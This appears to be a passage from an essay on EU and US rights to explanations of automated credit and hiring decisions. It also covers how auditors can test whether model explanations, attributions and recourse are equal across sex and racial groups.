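Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

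The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

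This right is stronger than the American one in two respects. A single word such as "income" would hardly explain the procedure, and a post hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would not describe the procedure the company actually applied. But the right covers only automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't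 already provide the same right.

The AI Act is taking effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the original text, Article 86 and most requirements for high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. These requirements include examining training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

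The Commission's proposal did not change the date of Article 86 but postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so it is arguable whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 yet. Under a revised consumer-credit directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can also ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and for a human to review it.

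### Whether explanations must be equally good

None of these rules expressly requires explanations to be equally good for different groups. The duties to give reasons set a minimum for each person:

| Rule | What it examines | What it requires of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Outcomes | Advance notice, but no reasons for a rejection |
| Title VII | Treatment and impact | No general duty to explain |
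| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, ban on discrimination | Treatment; impact is in dispute | No express standard for comparing groups |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, refusal notices | Reasons | Specific and accurate for each applicant |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Reasons | Intelligible and true to the procedure applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons | Clear and meaningful for each person |

A minimum standard will catch some inequality. If an explanation method gives the wrong reason to eight of every 100 refused women and to no refused men, those eight notices are unlawful. They would still be unlawful if the bank had misled eight men as well. But a bank that sends refused men a page of advice and refused women a single accurate line might still meet the American notice standard.

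Veldanda correctly argues that giving people *an* explanation, as the AI Act demands, is different from giving them an *equal* one. But Veldanda bases the duty to explain on Article 13, which mainly covers what a system's maker must tell the organisation using it. A refused applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86.

Discrimination law offers a better argument for equality. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction", and Regulation B defines a credit transaction to include information requirements. Suppose the toy bank chose its reasons by comparing men with applicants who just passed and women with all applicants. Each notice would be lawful on its own. But the bank would tell a man with the same record as the woman who scored 57 that his income was too low, which he could act on, and would tell her about her education. She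 could argue that the bank treated her differently because of her sex.

American regulators have come close to this view. In a 1994 policy statement on lending discrimination, they described a lender that found adverse information in a white couple's credit report, discussed it with them, learned that it was mistaken and made the loan. The lender refused a minority couple with a similar problem without discussing it with them. The regulators treated this difference in assistance as disparate treatment, but in their example it also led to the second couple being refused the loan. No court or regulator appears to have ruled that unequal explanations of the *same* decision break the Act.

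The strength of a discrimination claim over unequal explanations would depend on where the inequality came from. If a language model writes shorter letters to applicants with women's names, a woman could point to different treatment, although the bank may reply that it never intended any. If the explanation method LIME describes the model less accurately for women, the bank has still used the same method for everyone. Her claim would then be one of disparate impact, which the CFPB no longer recognises under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. EU law bans indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, in several areas, including sex discrimination in financial services. A claimant in the EU could argue that a neutral explanation method puts women at a particular disadvantage, but this too is untested.

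Any of these claims would be hard to prove because each applicant sees only one letter. The lender has all the letters, but none of these laws specifically requires an auditor to compare them.

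## What a predictions-only audit misses, and what to add

An auditor can meet New York City's legal requirements with a table of how often a tool selected people from each group. Learning how the tool reached those decisions takes more access. The four main kinds of access are a table of decisions by group, *queries* (the auditor submits real or made-up applications and sees the model's answers), the explanations the bank issues, and the model's internals, such as its formula or weights. A bank can grant one of these without the others, for example by handing over its refusal letters but not letting the auditor query the model.

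### One bank at each level of access

The bank that scores men on income and women on education would pass an audit that only compares decisions by group, because its approval rates and error rates are equal for men and women. An auditor who also has each applicant's income and education can find the difference in treatment. The bank approves every man and no woman among applicants with above-average income and below-average education, and does the reverse among applicants with below-average income and above-average education. The auditor has to look at these two kinds of applicant separately, because the differences cancel out overall.

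Ferrara describes a test for auditors who can see a ranking and its inputs, but not the formula. The auditor subtracts what the inputs predict from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures how strongly the remainders are associated. Our bank could pass a simple version of it. People with income $i$ and education $e$ score $(i+e)/2$ on average, which leaves a remainder of $(i-e)/2$ for a man and $(e-i)/2$ for a woman. Across all applicants, these remainders have the same distribution for men and women.

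An auditor can quickly detect the bank's use of sex by querying its model. Flipping an applicant's sex changes the decision half the time, so the chance of seeing no change in ten random applicants is about one in a thousand. A few more queries are enough to find the rule itself, since raising a woman's income never changes her result.

If the bank issues Shapley values, the auditor's findings depend on how the auditor summarises those values. The table shows four summaries of the attribution for income.

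| Summary | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all applicants | 0 | 0 |
| Average over approved applicants | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average size over all applicants, ignoring the sign | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation over all applicants | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The most obvious summary, in the first row, does not show the problem. Ignoring the sign reveals it here but not in the toy bank, where sex counts −3 for every woman and +3 for every man. Comparing the full distributions reveals the difference in both banks.

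An auditor with access to the internals can read this bank's formula. The weights of a neural network are much harder to interpret, so an auditor who has them will probably still rely on queries and attributions.

### What queries can replace

An auditor who can query the model doesn't need the bank's own attributions. Interventional Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for various combinations of inputs, so the auditor can compute them from queries and a sample of applicants. The auditor can also search for the smallest change that would reverse a refusal. An auditor who can choose which predictions to request can therefore test both attribution parity and recourse parity, which meets much of the need for examining explanations.

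A predictions-only audit can't check the quality of explanations. If a bank wrongly blames a woman's income for a refusal, the auditor can find the real reason by querying the model, but not what the bank told her. The auditor also has to read the refusal letters, both to check the stated reasons against the real ones and to compare the letters' wording.

### A six-step workflow

Popoola and Sheppard propose a six-step audit. The table applies the first four steps to the income-and-education bank and to the bank that lends on income alone, where men earn £10,000 more than women on average.

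| Step | Income-and-education bank | Income-only bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare outcomes by group | Equal | 69% of men approved, 31% of women |
| 2. Compare the distributions of attributions between matched people, and the quality or stability of explanations between groups | Attributions differ | Attributions match |
| 3. Flip the protected attribute and measure the change in attributions (EDiff) | 1.36 | 0 |
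| 4. Compare the average cost of recourse | Equal, if a standard deviation of income and one of education take the same effort | £6,400 for men, £10,100 for women |

In the fifth step, the auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 on data from a later period or from changed conditions, such as a recession, to see whether explanations go out of date faster for one group. In the sixth step, people from the affected groups read the explanations, and the auditor checks whether they can identify the main reason for a decision, know how to contest it, and consider it fair. Popoola and Sheppard treat the first four steps as a minimum for any system and recommend the last two for high-stakes decisions that regulators may examine.

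The workflow covers far more than a predictions-only audit, but I would change it in three ways. First, the auditor should check whether flipping the protected attribute changes any decisions before computing EDiff, because a changed decision takes less computation to find and is easier to interpret than a changed attribution. Second, step 3 treats any EDiff above zero as unfair, but estimation error alone will usually produce a small positive value, so the auditor should set a margin of error. The auditor should also specify interventional Shapley values, because with conditional values even the income-only bank has an EDiff of 10. Third, I would add a comparison of the letters that men and women receive for the same decision, because testing whether readers understand the letters might not reveal that one group's are shorter or less respectful.

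### Results depend on the explanation method

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations reveal the same unfairness as outcomes do. They trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) to predict high incomes from the Adult dataset and 2023 census data for California and Louisiana. They compared explanations from LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals.

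In the table below, the LIME and SHAP columns show how much more the protected attribute helped men than women, or white people than Black people, among those with a favourable prediction. The DiCE column shows how much more often counterfactuals changed the protected attribute for women than for men, or for Black people than for white people, among those with an unfavourable prediction. Parity gaps and DiCE figures are in percentage points.

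| Data and attribute | Parity gap | Parity gap without the attribute | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5 | 15.2 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 |
| California, sex | 10.8 | 6.4 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 |
| Louisiana, sex | 25.6 | 12.9 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 |
| Adult, race | 9.9 | 10.2 | 0.002 | −0.092 | 66 |
| California, race | 13.7 | 12.4 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 52 |
| Louisiana, race | 26.1 | 15.5 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 62 |

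The methods mostly agree on Louisiana but not on Adult. For race on Adult, LIME shows almost no difference, SHAP suggests that race counted in favour of Black people, and DiCE changed race far more often for Black people than for white people. Some disagreement is natural, because DiCE measures something different, and for different people. The samples were also small, with 100 people from each group for each type of result (50 in Louisiana). But an auditor who used only one method could reach a conclusion that another method would contradict.

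Papanikou and colleagues conclude that the methods are consistent with one another. They checked this by replacing inputs with their averages, starting with the ones each method ranked highest, and recording how far the model's predictions fell. On Adult, all three rankings did better than a random order. This is evidence that each method finds inputs that matter to the model, but it doesn't show that the methods agree about differences between groups.

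The choice of summary statistic mattered too. With LIME on Adult, the average size of the attribution for sex was nearly the same for men and women, but the signed averages showed that sex mostly counted against women.

Removing sex as an input halved the parity gap between men and women in Louisiana but barely changed it on Adult. A likely reason is that Adult, unlike the newer datasets, still has the "relationship" input, which reveals many people's sex. After sex was removed, SHAP gave more weight to relationship and marital status on Adult. An auditor who only flipped sex would have missed this shift. Removing race from Adult slightly increased the parity gap between white and Black people.

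Every model in the study had unequal outcomes, so these experiments can't show whether explanations reveal unfairness that a table of decisions would miss.

Settings within a single method also affect the result. Popoola and Sheppard's measure of unequal explanation stability, MESD, rose from about 0.001 to 0.006 on the Adult dataset as they increased the noise added to each person's inputs. Across the training methods they compared on the same data, MESD ranged from 0.0006 to 0.0043, so the noise setting mattered about as much as the training method. MESD was also higher with SHAP alone than with LIME alone. An auditor should therefore choose the explanation methods and their settings before seeing any results.

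### What the Equal Treatment tests detected

Mougan and colleagues provide more direct evidence of what parity tests miss. They trained models on four prediction tasks from California census data and compared nine pairs of racial groups on each task. For every pair, they trained one inspector on the attributions and another on the model's scores. If the inspector trained on the scores had an AUC below 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, they counted the pair as having no parity violation.

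By that standard, 16 of the 36 comparisons showed no parity violation. The inspector that used attributions scored above 0.55 in all 36. These are four of the comparisons where the two inspectors disagreed:

| Prediction | Groups | AUC from scores | AUC from attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | Black and other | 0.524 | 0.744 |
| Lived at the same address a year ago | Asian and mixed | 0.511 | 0.753 |
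| Commutes for more than 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.502 | 0.677 |
| Has a high income | Black and mixed | 0.523 | 0.603 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. When Mougan and colleagues assigned people to groups at random on the income task, the attribution inspector had an AUC of 0.501. For the nine real pairs on that task, its AUC ranged from 0.598 to 0.795, and every result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

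These results do not show that the models applied different rules to different races, since even the income-only bank violates Equal Treatment. But the test ignores inputs that the model doesn't use. In a simulation where one input was linked to group membership but irrelevant to the result, the attribution inspector stayed near 0.5, while an inspector given the raw inputs raised a false alarm. A violation is therefore a reason to find out which inputs are responsible and whether the model should use them.

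Whether a model passes depends on how good the inspector is. For one model of income, a decision tree reached an AUC of 0.634, while a logistic regression reached 0.821 on the same task. But a logistic regression would miss the income-and-education bank entirely. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of inspector and correct for running multiple tests.

### Why a pass is not a certificate

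Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed only from a model's inputs and outputs can never certify its reasoning as fair. For any such explanation method, they state, there is a fair model and an unfair model for which it gives the same explanations. (One sentence in their survey has it the other way round, with most methods able to tell fair models from unfair ones, but this seems to be a slip.)

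An auditor can test only some of the possible inputs, and two models can agree on all of those while differing on others. For example, if 300 random flips change no decisions, the auditor can be 95% confident that flips would change fewer than about 1% of decisions for similar applicants. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out unequal treatment of a small group. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so auditors should not rely only on explanations from the organisation they are auditing.

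Popoola and Sheppard say that a successful explanation audit gives a lower bound on fairness. I think this is backwards. If a fair model and an unfair one can produce the same explanations, passing the audit doesn't guarantee any minimum level of fairness. An auditor can instead establish a minimum amount of unfairness, by finding a violation and ruling out measurement error.

They also argue that explanation fairness depends on the explanation a person would have received if they had belonged to another group, which nobody can observe. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has only past decisions. An auditor who can query the model can submit the same application with a different sex and see what the model does. But the auditor still won't know whether the applicant's income or education would have been different too, because answering that requires assumptions about cause and effect.

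Inspecting a model's internals can provide some of the certainty that querying it can't. If a scorecard has no entry for sex, an auditor can prove by reading it that every possible applicant passes the attribute flip test. But the card could still include a postcode that acts as a proxy for race. Popoola and Sheppard accept that inspecting a model's weights and training data gives stronger assurance than explanations do, but point out that it still requires causal assumptions.

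### Small subgroups, many tests and cost

Auditors often call a gap unfair if it exceeds a fixed threshold, such as ten percentage points. Ferrara shows why this works badly when groups differ in size. If the true approval rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 22 points for a subgroup of 20 people and 2 points for a subgroup of 2,000. A ten-point threshold would flag many random differences in the small subgroup and ignore a real five-point gap in the large one. When Ferrara split COMPAS into training and test data in 20 different ways, the gap for one small subgroup exceeded the fixed threshold in about half of the splits.

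Ferrara's alternative adapts to the size of the subgroup. It uses a standard statistical test for large subgroups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. The Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior assumption to give a range of plausible gaps. If that range is wide and includes zero, the auditor should report that the data are insufficient, not that the model is fair.

The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Ferrara's version of Adult has five racial categories, four age bands and two sexes, which define 89 subgroups when taken singly and in every combination. If the auditor tested each subgroup at the usual 5% level, we would expect four or five false alarms even if the model were fair to all of them. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.0006, but then the auditor would miss more real gaps in small subgroups. Testing several explanation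 measures with several methods multiplies the number of tests. Ferrara also warns that an auditor can hide bias by reporting only the most favourable measure, and recommends publishing every measure tested.

Attributions also take far more computation than flips. Flipping one applicant's sex takes one extra query. The 14 inputs in Adult have 16,384 subsets, so an exact Shapley calculation that compares one applicant with 100 others could take about 1.6 million queries. Programs usually reduce the number of queries by sampling subsets, which adds noise. A much faster method for decision trees uses the structure of the trees, so the auditor needs access to the model's internals. Mougan and colleagues found that LIME took considerably longer than this tree method and gave less stable results.

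An auditor with a limited budget should therefore start with outcomes and flips, then compute attributions for a sample of people. The last two steps of Popoola and Sheppard's workflow are demanding in a different way, because one requires data collected over time and the other requires human participants.

### Reading the two results together

An outcome test and a matched test of attributions can give four combinations of results, each with its own likely causes.

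If outcomes are unequal but matched people get the same reasons, the auditor should look first at the data. The groups probably differ in the inputs the model uses, as they do at the income-only bank. The model may still be unfair, because someone chose those inputs. The auditor should check whether they mean the same thing in both groups, whether any of them is a proxy, and whether other inputs would predict equally well with a smaller gap.

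Equal outcomes with different reasons suggest that the model is offsetting one difference with another, or that the explanation method is at fault. Flipping each person's recorded sex helps to tell which. If the flip changes people's scores, the model treats similar people differently. If the attributions differ only for sex, the model is probably adding a flat bonus, whereas differences spread over income and education suggest separate standards. If flips never change a score but the attributions still differ, the auditor should check whether the explanation method used conditional Shapley values or unrealistic combinations of inputs.

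When outcomes and reasons are both unequal, the auditor can estimate how much of the outcome gap comes from the rule. Suppose the income-only bank starts adding five points to every man's score. It now approves 84% of men and 31% of women, a gap of 53 percentage points. If the auditor resubmits all the women's applications as men's, their approval rate rises to 50%. So the rule accounts for 19 percentage points of the gap, and the difference in incomes accounts for the other 34. The split depends on which applications the auditor resubmits. Resubmitting the men's as women's attributes 15 percentage points to the rule.

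The auditor should also count how many individual decisions change. At the income-and-education bank, resubmitting every woman's application as a man's leaves the approval rate at 50% but changes half of the individual decisions.

A model with equal outcomes and equal reasons across groups may be fair, but it may also be useless. A model that approves everyone passes both tests, and the network trained on the German credit records almost certainly approved everyone. The auditor should check that the model predicts better than a constant answer and that the sample was large enough to detect a gap that matters.

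### Which test needs which access

The table assumes that the auditor has a realistic sample of applicants and knows which group each person belongs to.

| Meaning | Test | Access needed | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution parity, whole groups | Train several inspectors to guess the group from the attributions | Queries or the issued attributions | That similar people get the same decision |
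| Attribution parity, matched people | Flip the protected attribute, then compute EDiff with interventional values | Queries | That outcomes are equal or that no input is a proxy |
| Explanation quality parity | Compare fidelity and stability by group | Queries and the issued explanations | That the explanations are accurate enough to rely on |
| Recourse parity | Compare the effort needed for approval and the share of people who can achieve it | Queries and information about what applicants can change | That approval rates are equal or that the bank gives useful advice |
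| Justification parity | Compare letters for the same decision, using name swaps within each group as a baseline | The issued letters, and queries to the system that writes them | That the stated reasons are true |
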